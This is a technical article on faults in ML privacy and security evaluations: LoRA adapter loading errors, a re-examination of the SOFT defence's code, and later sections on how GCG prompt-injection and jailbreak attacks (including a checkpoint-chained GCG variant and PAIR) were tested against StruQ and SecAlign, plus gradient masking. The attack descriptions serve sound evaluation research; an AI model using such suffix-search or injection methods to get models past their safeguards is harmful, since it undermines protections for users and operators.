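A folder with only an adapter either loads properly or causes an error. The loader silently returns the base model alone only if the folder also contains a copy of the base model and PEFT is not installed, if the adapter's weights fail to load, or if the script passed in the base model's name.

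Folders that contain both an adapter and a full model are riskier. If a run trained the base weights along with the adapter and the script saved both, the loader used to discard the trained base weights and combine the adapter with the original base model. After the fix, it uses the trained base weights. If the full model is instead a merged one, its weights are already W + sBA, with s = α/r as before. Before the fix, the loader ignored these merged weights and rebuilt the same model from the named base and the adapter. After the fix, it applies the adapter a second time, to the merged weights, which gives W + 2sBA. A privacy attack then measures a different model from the one that was trained.

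The new rule applies only to local folders. If someone uploads a folder with both an adapter and a full model to the Hub, and others load it by its Hub name, the loader reverts to the named base model. The same files can therefore produce different models on the authors' machine and a reader's. Keeping the adapter and the full model in separate folders avoids the problem in every version.

A wrong path to the base model is less dangerous when nothing is stored there, because loading fails with an error. Julian, a user of the LongLoRA models, got such an error because `adapter_config.json` gave the base model's location as `/dataset/pretrained-models/Llama-2-13b-hf`, a folder on the developers' own machine. If he had kept another Llama model at that path, the loader would have attached the adapter to it. A reply in *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows* suggests editing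 the path in `adapter_config.json` after saving, to point to the local base model. The file can also record the base model's exact version in the `revision` field. This field is empty in Hugging Face's printed examples, so the loader would take whatever version is current.

### Keys that don't match

When a script loads a state dict into a model, some keys may be missing (in the model but not the file) and others unexpected (in the file but not the model). By default, PyTorch's loading function raises an error in either case. With strict=False, it loads the keys that match and returns lists of the missing and unexpected ones, but the script can continue without checking them.

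An adapter file contains none of the base model's keys, so a script that loads it into a complete model has to use `strict=False` and then check whether any keys are missing that shouldn't be. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, has a function for this, `validate_missing_and_unexpected_for_lora`, which takes separate lists of missing and unexpected keys for the base model and the adapter. It raises an error if base keys are missing after the base model has loaded, if adapter keys are missing after the adapter has loaded, or if either file contains unexpected keys.

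The adapter loader that Hugging Face added to Transformers in 2023 checked only for unexpected keys, according to its code comments. An empty adapter file has none, so the loader would create a new adapter, copy nothing into it and print no warning. Because the new adapter's matrix B starts at zero, the resulting model would be identical to the base model. PEFT's own loader now warns about missing adapter keys. One user on Hugging Face's forum reported a warning that listed matrices A and B as missing in every layer, and noticed that the model's output was worse. But the script keeps running after the warning, so a researcher who runs hundreds of evaluations may never see it.

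PEFT's troubleshooting guide describes a common error with the same result. Some scripts try to load a trained adapter with get_peft_model, the function that creates one before training. It doesn't load saved weights, so the model starts with a new adapter whose B matrix is zero. The correct function is PeftModel.from_pretrained.

Missing keys in an ordinary checkpoint are easier to notice, because Transformers fills the gaps with new random values and prints a warning. In *Loading a trained model gives an error that weights are randomly initialized*, a user saved a PEFT-wrapped model and added a config.json by hand. The saved keys began with "base_model.model.", the prefix that PEFT adds, so the ordinary loader didn't recognise them and left the trained weights unused. A reply in *Missing config.json file after AutoTraining* suggests renaming the adapter file to pytorch_model.bin, the usual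 name for a full checkpoint, but this would cause the same mismatch.

A language model with random weights gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average loss per token would be about ln(128,256), or 11.8, whereas a trained model typically has a loss of 2 or 3 on ordinary text. A membership inference attack on the random model would have an AUC of about 0.5, but anyone who looked at the losses would see the fault at once.

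A script can also get the lists of missing and unexpected keys from Transformers by passing output_loading_info=True, and stop if either contains a key it shouldn't. This would catch most of the failures above, but not an adapter with the wrong settings. For example, the use_rslora entry in adapter_config.json determines whether BA is scaled by α/r, as in ordinary LoRA, or by α/√r, as in a variant called rsLoRA. Hugging Face advises people who write this file by hand to leave out entries they don't understand, such as use_rslora. That is safe for an ordinary LoRA adapter, but for one trained with rsLoRA at r = 128 and α = 256, omitting the entry would reduce the scaling factor from 22.6 to 2. Every key would still match, and the file would still have the right size.

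Some differences after loading are harmless. The user in *Missing trainable parameters in a loaded LoRA model* had 1,479,172 trainable parameters before saving and 1,184,260 after loading, although the total number of parameters had not changed. The difference, 294,912, is exactly the size of a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of the user's RoBERTa-base model. PEFT had attached the adapter but frozen it, as it does by default when it loads one for inference rather than further training. In *Trainer is not saving all layers when fine-tuning Llama with P-Tuning*, the checkpoint lacked a small network that generates trained prompts. This was probably intentional too, because some methods of this type drop parameters that the finished model doesn't need, according to Hugging Face's *Better Trainer error when prompt learning with loading best model*.

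### Tokenizers and chat templates

None of the three files that PEFT writes contains the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens. The training script has to save it separately, and the attack script often loads the base model's tokenizer instead. This makes no difference if training did not change the vocabulary. If training added a marker token, the base tokenizer splits the marker into several ordinary tokens. The model then never receives the token it learned to recognise, and a defence that relies on the marker appears to fail.

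Chat models also depend on a template, a fixed pattern of special tokens around each message. If the training and attack scripts use different templates, the training texts reach the model in an unfamiliar format and may have a higher loss. That would weaken a membership inference attack independently of any defence. The weights can all be correct, so checks on keys and file sizes won't reveal the problem. Researchers can catch it by saving the token IDs for a few formatted examples during training and comparing them with those the attack script produces.

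### The round-trip test

A round-trip test checks whether the model that comes back from disk is the one that the script saved. It takes a few minutes:

1. Choose about 20 texts, at least half of them from the training data. Include any new tokens. Store both the text and the token numbers.
2. Before saving, switch the trained model to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout (the random disabling of parts of the network during training). Run it on the stored token numbers.
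3. Record the log-probability of each actual next token, and the model's scores for all possible next tokens at the end of each text. For Llama-3.2-3B, 20 sets of these scores take about 10 MB in 32-bit precision.
4. Save the model with the same call that the experiment uses, and end the process.
5. Start a new process and load the model with the attack script's own loading code, in the software environment where the attack will run. Tokenize the stored texts again and check that the numbers match.
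6. Run the reloaded model on the same inputs and find the largest difference from the recorded values.
7. Load the base model from its original source, run it on the same inputs, and compare it with both the recorded values and the reloaded model.

The model should be reloaded in a new process because PEFT modifies the base model in memory when it adds an adapter. A script that "reloads" within the training process may still be using the trained weights, regardless of what it saved to disk. The comparison before and after reloading should use scores rather than generated text, because generation often involves random sampling. Hugging Face lists sampling, dropout and rounding from merging quantised weights as ordinary reasons for a reloaded model to give different results.

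The allowable difference depends on the precision. In 32-bit on the same machine, the values should usually agree to within about 0.0001. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can shift a score in that range by that much. One way to set a tolerance is to run the trained model twice before saving, with different batch sizes, and allow a few times the largest difference between the two runs. A merged model needs a wider tolerance because merging rounds the sum of W and the adapter's product.

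The comparison with the base model shows whether the tolerance is tight enough to be useful. In the toy example from the first section, text A had an average score of −1.2 under the fine-tuned model and −2.7 under the base model. A tolerance of 0.01 separates them easily, while a tolerance of 2 would accept either. Taken together, the comparisons give four possible results:

| Reloaded model matches the recorded values | Reloaded model matches the base model | Likely explanation |
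|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The trained model survived saving and loading |
| No | Yes | The script lost the trained weights, or loaded the base model |
| No | No | Some weights are missing, or the adapter has the wrong base or settings |
| Yes | Yes | Training changed nothing, or the tolerance is too wide |

The test passes only if the base model falls outside the tolerance. Otherwise, the six Opacus models whose adapters never trained would have passed, because a script can save and reload unchanged weights perfectly. If a defence changes the model only slightly, the difference from the base model may be close to the tolerance. In that case, the training texts are the best place to look for a difference.

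The test can't detect training that went wrong but did change the model. If a script trained all the weights when the paper says LoRA, or trained on the non-members by mistake, saving and reloading the model correctly will preserve the error. The result also holds only for the folder and software versions tested. An attack script that later receives a different path will load a different model, and upgrading Transformers can change what the same folder produces.

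## Tracing one published result through its code: the SOFT defence

The released SOFT code contains several of the faults described so far: a loop that unfreezes every weight after the LoRA wrapper is applied, a save call that keeps only the adapter, and an attack that runs on a model reloaded from disk. Zhang and colleagues also published enough numbers to test how far those faults explain the results.

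### How SOFT changes the training data

SOFT tries to stop the loss from falling too far on the exact wording of any one training text, since loss-based attacks depend on that fall. The method has four phases:

1. Warm-up: the script trains the base model once on all the original texts.
2. Selection: it computes the model's average loss on a small validation set, then the loss on each training text. It selects every training text whose loss is below that average.
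3. Obfuscation: a commercial language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, paraphrases the selected texts. A parameter α sets how much of each original stays. At the default of 0.5, the first half stays and the second half is paraphrased.
4. Fine-tuning: the model trains on the paraphrases together with the texts that were not selected.

The last three phases repeat on every pass through the data. Suppose the average validation loss is 2.5 per token and a training text starts at 2.9. The script trains on the text unchanged, which lowers its loss to 2.3. On the next pass the loss is below the threshold, so the model trains on a paraphrase instead. The loss on the original wording is then less likely to fall further, so the text stays hard to distinguish from one the model has never seen.

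The repository's README, also by Zhang and colleagues, gives the instructions for the paraphrasing model. For prose, the model should replace every word with one that has a different root, while keeping the meaning. For code, it should rename variables and functions and rewrite comments without changing what the program does.

The design should still leave some trace of membership. The warm-up uses every text in its original wording, and Zhang and colleagues found that even one epoch (one pass through the data) causes significant leakage. At the default α, half of each selected text also stays unchanged, and the attack scores the whole text. The warm-up may have less effect than an ordinary epoch, because in the paper's pseudocode it is a single update on the average loss. Even so, an AUC only slightly above 0.5 would be a very good result for this method.

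### The published figures

For each of six kinds of text, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 texts for three epochs. They then attacked it with those texts as members and 1,000 others from the same source as non-members. These are the averages over their ten attacks, with the true-positive rate (TPR) measured at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

| Texts | AUC, base | AUC, undefended | AUC, defended | TPR, base | TPR, undefended | TPR, defended |
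|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.509 | 0.766 | 0.527 | 1.4% | 21.7% | 1.5% |
| HackerNews | 0.499 | 0.808 | 0.519 | 1.1% | 34.7% | 1.5% |
| PubMed papers | 0.502 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 1.0% | 42.1% | 1.3% |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 0.511 | 0.829 | 0.532 | 0.5% | 27.4% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.502 | 0.858 | 0.537 | 1.3% | 54.2% | 2.4% |
| GitHub code | 0.628 | 0.827 | 0.607 | 7.8% | 35.7% | 8.3% |

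Across all six, the defence lowered the average AUC from 0.819 to 0.540. The strongest attack was usually Ratio, which compares the model's loss on a text with a reference model's loss on the same text. On arXiv papers, Ratio identified 89.2 per cent of members in the undefended model and 2.1 per cent in the defended one.

The defence also appeared to reduce the model's performance only slightly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a lower value means the model predicts text better. On arXiv papers it was 12.26 for the base model, 9.78 after undefended fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT. When a language model graded answers to questions about the training texts, the defended models averaged about 0.66 and the undefended ones 0.68.

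On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Zhang and colleagues also compared SOFT with DP-LoRA, which trains an adapter with differential privacy. The two methods gave nearly the same perplexity, but the loss attack had an AUC of 0.656 against DP-LoRA and 0.517 against SOFT.

### Three faults in the released code

Ertan and colleagues examined the latest version of the repository on 19 January 2026. They describe three faults in an appendix, each of which leads to the next:

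1. Training: finetune.py adds a LoRA adapter to the model and then marks every weight as trainable. The paper's main tables are supposed to show full fine-tuning, which needs no adapter.
2. Saving: the script calls the trainer's save_model function. Because the model has a PEFT wrapper, the function saves only the adapter, and the changes to the base weights are lost.
3. Loading: main.py loads the saved folder with AutoModelForCausalLM. According to Ertan and colleagues, this function finds no full set of weights and returns the base model without the adapter.

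The adapter code may be left over from the paper's LoRA experiments. Zhang and colleagues set α to twice the rank by default in those experiments, and 128 was one of the ranks they tried. The script uses r = 128 and α = 256. (This α is LoRA's scaling constant, not SOFT's paraphrasing parameter.)

Merging the adapter into the base weights before saving would have kept everything the model had learned. Ertan and colleagues reject this fix because the merged model would still have been produced by training the weights and adapter together. It might have been good enough for a privacy test, since the calculation in the second section suggests that such a model behaves much like a fully fine-tuned one.

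When they ran the released code, the attacks on the defended model had an AUC of about 0.50, close to the published values. They could not reproduce the undefended baseline of about 0.8 with the same code. Many faults give an AUC near 0.5, so the match on the defended model is weak evidence about where the published numbers came from, and the failure to reproduce the baseline is more informative.

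### Whether the loader drops the adapter

The loading step is the least certain part of this account. As the last section explained, versions of Transformers without adapter support stop with an error when given an adapter-only folder, while newer ones load the base model and attach the adapter. The function would return the base model alone only if something else went wrong.

The attack almost certainly ran with one of the newer versions of Transformers, which support adapters, because Llama-3.2-3B needs version 4.43 (July 2024) or later. The loader also needs PEFT, but the training script imports it, and the README by Zhang and colleagues sets up one software environment for both training and attack. Any pinned versions that can run the training script on this model should therefore also load the adapter.

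Ertan and colleagues support their claim with a link to the documentation for Transformers 5.0.0rc2, a pre-release version newer than the SOFT paper. They don't mention in their appendix comparing the loaded model's outputs with the base model's, which would have settled the question.

They could still be right about what happened in their own run. If the adapter file was empty, or its keys didn't match, the loader could have returned a model identical to the base. The README includes a command for training on eight GPUs with DeepSpeed, and saving from several GPUs can produce an incomplete file.

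The paper's other experiments suggest that the original team's attack code could use adapters. In the DP-LoRA comparison, the AUC of the loss attack rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues relaxed the privacy setting, from 0.504 at ε = 0.01 to 0.656 at ε = 100. If the code had dropped the adapters, the AUC would have stayed at about 0.501, the base model's score, for every ε. The team's ordinary LoRA models also scored above the base model, for example 0.601 with the loss attack on arXiv papers.

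If the adapter was loaded, correctly trained LoRA models give a rough upper limit on how much it would have raised the AUC. In runs by Ertan and colleagues, three epochs of LoRA on undefended arXiv papers gave an AUC of 0.685 for the loss attack and 0.842 for Ratio. An adapter from the released script should raise the AUC less, because most of the learning was in the base weights, which the script didn't save. The adapter's first update is about a quarter as large as the update to the matrices it modifies, and it modifies an eighth of each layer's weights.

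The loss attack might therefore score only slightly above 0.5 on such a model, while Ratio would probably show a clearer increase. The exact values depend on the learning rate and how the adapter develops after the first step. An AUC of about 0.50 in the re-run can't show whether the adapter was missing or just weak.

In both cases, the released scripts discard most of what the model learned, so they can't test a fully fine-tuned model, with or without the defence.

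### What the missing baseline implies

If the released scripts had produced the whole table, the undefended column would also be close to 0.5. Its average is 0.819, so Zhang and colleagues must have obtained at least that column another way. They may have used an earlier script without the adapter, attacked the model while it was still in memory, or recovered the full weights from DeepSpeed's own checkpoints. Any of these methods would also have worked for the defended model.

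At least part of the table therefore came from code that differed from the released code, so the faults in the released code can't prove or rule out that the published defence figures came from the base model. The team could have produced the undefended column with a working script and the defended column with the faulty one, in which case comparing the two columns would be meaningless.

### Comparing the defended model with the base model

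The published tables allow a partial check. If the attacks on the defended model actually ran on the base model, the two columns should agree, including on texts where the base model doesn't score 0.5.

GitHub code is the obvious place to look because eight of the ten attacks on the base version of Pythia-6.9B had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.79 there, while most scored close to 0.5 on other texts. The defence results are for Llama-3.2-3B, so they have to be compared with that model's base figures, which are lower. On GitHub code, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.653 against the base Llama model and 0.625 against the defended one. Comparing the defended Llama model with Pythia's 0.737 would wrongly suggest a large difference.

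The defended model follows the base model's pattern, with a higher AUC on GitHub code and values near 0.5 elsewhere. The undefended model doesn't, since its average AUC on GitHub code, 0.827, is similar to its averages on the other texts. But a defence that worked would also produce the base model's pattern. The base model's high AUC on GitHub code probably reflects a mismatch between members and non-members, and removing the signs of memorisation would leave that mismatch in place.

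The individual entries are more useful. The loss attack involves no randomness, so the same weights and the same texts should give almost exactly the same AUC. Ertan and colleagues also attacked the base model on five of the six kinds of text, using the same benchmark split, which provides an independent reference. In this table, "2025" marks the figures from the SOFT paper and "2026" those from the re-examination:

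| Texts | Loss, base (2025) | Loss, base (2026) | Loss, defended (2025) | Ratio, base (2025) | Ratio, base (2026) | Ratio, defended (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.493 | 0.516 | 0.558 |
| HackerNews | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| PubMed papers | 0.478 | 0.481 | 0.496 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.541 |
| Pile CC | 0.502 | 0.489 | 0.519 | 0.510 | 0.482 | 0.552 |
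| Wikipedia | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.488 | 0.510 | 0.576 |
| GitHub code | 0.653 | not tested | 0.625 | 0.507 | not tested | 0.516 |

For the loss attack, the two teams' base figures differ by at most 0.013. The defended figures are higher than both teams' base figures on all five kinds of text that both tested. The same is true for Ratio, with larger gaps.

Eight of the ten attacks query the model directly (the others are the word-count classifier and an ensemble of several attacks). For these eight, the SOFT paper reports 40 pairs of base and defended figures on the five kinds of text other than GitHub code. The defended figure is higher in 37 of the pairs, but these 37 results aren't independent, because most of the attacks use the same loss.

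The exception is GitHub code, where six of the eight attacks scored lower on the defended model than on the base model. But the word-count classifier, which never uses the model, also scored lower in the defended model's column, as described in the first section. The columns may therefore be based on different samples of texts, or on different random splits for the classifier.

If the samples did differ, some of the gaps could be due to chance. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.018. Outside GitHub code, the loss attack's gaps are between 0.017 and 0.029, which could be noise. The Ratio gap of 0.088 on Wikipedia is nearly five standard deviations, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

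The paper also tests SOFT with weaker paraphrasers on arXiv papers: the language model BART, a tool that substitutes individual words, and a small sequence-to-sequence model. Zhang and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Attack | Base model | SOFT, main result | BART | Word substitution | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.508 | 0.525 | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.616 |
| ReCall | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.564 | 0.566 | 0.609 |
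| Ratio | 0.493 | 0.558 | 0.563 | 0.555 | 0.597 |
| Word counts | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.508 |

ReCall measures how much putting an unrelated text in front changes the model's predictions. If the attacks had run on the base model each time, the paraphraser would have made no difference. The first three rows vary and the word-count row barely changes, as expected if the attacks used the trained models.

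However, these runs may have used different settings from the main table. With the small paraphrasing model, the loss attack identified 22.2 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent with no defence. Even a weak defence shouldn't make members easier to identify.

The perplexity figures show that training changed the defended model, whose loss on arXiv papers fell about 69 per cent as much as the undefended model's. The figures don't prove that the attacks used the same weights, because Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate evaluation tool, which may have loaded the model differently.

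The published numbers are therefore hard to explain if the attacks ran on the base model alone. They are easier to explain if the attacks ran on the base model with a weak adapter, which would also raise most AUCs slightly and Ratio's the most. However, a working defence would produce much the same numbers. The file sizes of the original checkpoints could settle the question by showing whether the script saved an adapter or a full model.

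### The corrected runs

To measure SOFT properly, Ertan and colleagues wrote their own training and evaluation code. They removed the adapter from the full fine-tuning runs, saved the complete weights and checked that loading restored them. They kept the original data preparation, loss-based selection and text replacement during training, and used the paraphrasing model named in the repository, a version of GPT-4o mini. They ran separate experiments with ordinary LoRA. They did not include GitHub code.

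They plot SOFT's corrected AUCs in a figure and don't list them in their tables. They do report that SOFT came between undefended fine-tuning and their own defence, SAGE, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the tables give AUCs for those two. If the order holds for each kind of text, SOFT's average AUC must lie within these ranges:

| Texts | SOFT paper | Corrected, LoRA | Corrected, full fine-tuning |
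|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.86–0.96 |
| HackerNews | 0.519 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.86–0.96 |
| PubMed papers | 0.518 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Pile CC | 0.532 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Wikipedia | 0.537 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.84–0.96 |

Unlike the corrected averages, the SOFT paper's averages include the word-count classifier and the ensemble. The full fine-tuning column is the one to compare with the SOFT paper's main result. Under full fine-tuning, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the attacks identified an average of 85 to 86 per cent of members with SOFT and 95 per cent without it. The SOFT paper reported averages of 1.3 to 2.5 per cent for the same five kinds of text.

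On these figures, the defence does very little, but a pattern in the table makes this conclusion less secure. In all 40 pairs of rates, from eight attacks on five kinds of text, the rate with SOFT is between 0.88 and 0.92 times the rate without it. For example, on all five kinds of text, the Ratio attack identified every member without the defence and 90.1 or 90.2 per cent with it.

That is what one would expect if SOFT had hidden about a tenth of the training texts and left the rest fully exposed. Suppose the attack identifies all of the exposed 90 per cent and, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, about one in a hundred of the hidden ones. The expected rate is then:

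0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 1% = 90.1%

The same calculation gives an estimate of the missing AUC. An AUC is an average over members, so hiding a tenth of them would change the undefended average of 0.96 on arXiv papers to about:

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.91

This is within the table's range. Both calculations rely on the pattern in the figures, and in their account of the corrected code, Ertan and colleagues don't say what share of the texts they replaced.

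The method in the SOFT paper should replace a much larger share of the members. Before training, the members and the validation texts have similar losses, so roughly half of the members should be below the validation average. As training lowers the members' losses, more of them should fall below it. However, the released training script takes an option called select_ratio, and the README by Zhang and colleagues shows only the placeholder X for its value. If the corrected runs used a ratio of 0.1, they tested a much weaker version of the defence than the paper describes.

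This would also affect the comparison with SAGE. SAGE paraphrases the prose in every training document, generating several versions and choosing one that keeps the meaning but shares few words with the original. In the table with SOFT's rates, the attacks on arXiv papers identified an average of 44 per cent of members with SAGE and 85 per cent with SOFT. Part of that difference may be due to how many documents each method rewrote.

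Ertan and colleagues present SAGE as the better method, so a poor result for SOFT helps their case. That is a reason to look closely at the settings they chose for SOFT. It doesn't make their findings about the code wrong, and anyone can check the lines they cite.

The corrected code doesn't reproduce the original baseline either. On undefended arXiv papers, the loss attack had an AUC of 1.000 in the corrected runs and 0.822 in the SOFT paper. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it identified 100 per cent of members in the corrected runs and 13.1 per cent in the paper. Both teams describe three epochs of full fine-tuning on the same model and benchmark. A higher learning rate in the corrected runs could explain the difference, since it would make the model memorise more. Alternatively, the published baseline might come from something other than ordinary full fine-tuning.

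This matters because SOFT may protect a model that has memorised a moderate amount but fail on one that has memorised nearly everything. A fair test would first reproduce the undefended baseline of about 0.8, then apply SOFT with the paper's loss threshold and report how many texts it replaced on each pass.

As of 25 August 2026, the README in Zhang and colleagues' repository had no correction notice, didn't mention the criticism, and still gave the same commands for training and attack. This doesn't show that they have left the criticism unanswered. A reply, a corrected paper or a badge from the conference's artifact evaluation (its separate review of code and data) could appear elsewhere, and the scripts could change without a change to the README.

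## Running the attack that tests the model

The attack script can produce a wrong result even when the right model has loaded. It must build the inputs, search for ones that make the model misbehave, keep the search within the paper's limits, and decide which attempts succeeded. The attacks in this section change only the model's input, unlike attacks that retrain the model.

### Optimising for one prompt and scoring another

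A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a user asks a model to process, such as a web page. Sizhe Chen and colleagues developed two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions. StruQ marks the user's request and the data with separate delimiters and trains the model to obey only the request. *SecAlign* (2024) adds preference training, which makes the model more likely to respond correctly to an injected prompt and less likely to give the response the attacker wants.

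Chen's team tested both defences with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to the injected instruction. The suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks. At each step, GCG uses gradients to pick out promising token replacements, tries them and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on a target response. In these tests, the injected instruction tells the model to print "Hacked", and the attack succeeds if the response begins with that word. The search runs for at most 500 steps.

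In *Alignment Under Pressure*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) retrained both defences from the released set-ups and ran the same attack. Their success rates didn't match the published ones, so they looked at the original code. It computed GCG's loss under one prompt template and tested the finished suffix under another. Both steps should have used the same template, because GCG tunes the suffix to one exact input and the suffix can stop working when the text around it changes.

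These are the attack success rates before and after the replication, which used 50 randomly chosen prompts:

| Defence | Model | Published | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 42% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 6% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1% | 18% |

With 50 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. They are roughly 76 to 94 per cent for StruQ on Mistral, 10 to 31 per cent for SecAlign on Mistral, and 2 to 16 per cent for SecAlign on Llama-3, where the attack succeeded three times. Yang and colleagues had measured 10, 60, 0 and 30 per cent for the four rows in a run on ten prompts.

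They say only that the mismatch "likely" made the published rates too low. Because they retrained the defended models, some of the gap may come from differences in training. They don't report attacking the same weights with both the mismatched and matching templates, which would isolate the effect of the mismatch. They also don't report a reply from Chen's team.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) avoids the retraining problem by using the Llama-3 models that Chen's team released. GCG succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against StruQ on two benchmarks, and 72 per cent of the time against SecAlign on one of them. But these benchmarks use different tasks from the original one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect either. Both re-evaluations found StruQ much weaker than published. Their attack success rates against SecAlign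 on Llama-3 were 6 and 72 per cent, which suggests that the task matters a great deal.

Even with the template corrected, GCG may not search well enough to find suffixes that work. Yang and colleagues built a stronger version that first attacks the undefended model, then works through the checkpoints saved during the defence's training, starting each search from the suffix found in the previous one. It succeeded on 88 per cent of prompts against SecAlign on Llama-3, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary GCG. Few real attackers would have those checkpoints, but the result shows that working suffixes existed and GCG wasn't finding them. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents an attack designed around the model's architecture and reports success on up to 57.5 per cent of 40 examples against a Llama-3 model with SecAlign. For that model, the weak search seems to have lowered the measured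 attack success rate more than the template error did.

#### A check on the loss

GCG's own loss can reveal a template mismatch. If the total loss on the target response is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the model gives the whole response a probability above one half. Each token must then also have a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most probable next token will produce the response. If a script records a failure after a search that ended with a total loss of 0.1, the loss and the test must have used different inputs, weights or ways of generating text.

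The SecAlign paper reports that GCG quickly brings the loss close to zero against StruQ, but the published attack success rate for StruQ on Llama-3 was 4 per cent. These results contradict each other if they describe the same model. They may describe different models, since the team tested several.

Testing the attack on an undefended model might not have exposed the error. *SecAlign* reports GCG success rates of 89 and 97 per cent on its undefended models, which would have suggested that the attack worked. An undefended model already tends to follow the injected instruction, so a suffix optimised for a slightly incorrect prompt may still succeed.

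### Deciding which attempts succeeded

Scoring an attack is harder when the attacker wants an AI agent to take an action than when the attacker wants a response that begins with "Hacked", because the script has to work out what the agent tried to do. SecAlign's evaluation code reports an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which injected text tries to make an agent call the attacker's tool. *Heads of Security* (2026) traces how the scoring works. The agent has to write its tool calls in a set text format, and a parser sorts the outputs into successful attacks, unsuccessful attacks and invalid outputs that it can't read. The overall rate counts the invalid outputs as failed attacks.

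Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are invalid and 10 of the other 40 call the attacker's tool. The attack success rate is 10 per cent over all outputs and 25 per cent over the valid ones. A defence that damaged the model's ability to write tool calls would lower the first rate without making the model better at ignoring injections. A paper could reasonably count invalid outputs as failed attacks, since a real agent couldn't act on them, but the rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the share of valid outputs. The InjecAgent figures also depend on the prompt layout, the choice of cases and which parts of the prompt the model treats as trusted, so *Heads of Security* warns against comparing the 0.5 per cent directly with its own results.

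For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training, researchers usually have another language model judge the responses. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, used three judges on the same attacks. One was a substitute for StrongREJECT, a published scoring rubric. Here are the attack success rates for two of their seven attacks on a Llama model, with the rate for the plain request first:

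| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3 | StrongREJECT substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 11% → 17% | 2% → 9% | 28% → 25% |
| PAIR | 5% → 52% | 1% → 7% | 26% → 78% |

The substitute marked about 30 per cent of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks, so a model that refused everything would have shown an attack success rate of about 30 per cent. It also flagged responses to harmless requests. Luo and colleagues kept the substitute's figures in their table but left them out of the statistical analysis. The other two judges also differ a lot. PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, looks very effective when judged by Llama Guard but fairly weak when judged by Qwen3. Llama Guard also guided PAIR's search, which may have favoured responses that it counts as harmful.

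### Gradient masking

Research on image classifiers has a longer record of faulty attacks. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Papers usually limit the change in each pixel to at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Common limits are 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack.

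The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. It then brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and repeats. FGSM, an older attack, takes a single step.

Both attacks depend on the gradient pointing towards nearby adversarial examples. Gradient masking means that it doesn't, even though the adversarial examples are still there. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three causes:

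- The gradient doesn't exist or is wrong, because of a step that has no useful derivative or a numerical fault.
- The gradient changes from one run to the next, because the defence is random.
- The gradient is too small or too large to use.

For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But a change of 0.03 can take a pixel from 0.54 to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, and enough such changes can fool the classifier.

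Attackers commonly use BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) when a rounding step blocks useful gradients. The script runs the real rounding step when it computes the output, but substitutes another gradient when it works backwards, usually by treating the step as if it left its input unchanged.

Gradient masking can come from the defended model, in which case even correct attack code can be a poor test, or from a faulty attack script. Checking that every step is differentiable doesn't rule out masking, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models.

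### Sabre's impossible figures

Sabre is a defence that processes each image before passing it to a classifier. The Sabre paper, accepted at the security conference IEEE S&P 2024, reported that the defence cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 per cent at ε = 8/255. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind found several signs of gradient masking in the published figures.

One figure showed an accuracy of over 60 per cent on MNIST at ε = 0.5. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains why this is impossible. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same mid-grey square. The classifier can then only guess among ten digits, which limits any defence to about 10 per cent accuracy. A higher reported accuracy means that the attack failed to find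 inputs that fool the classifier.

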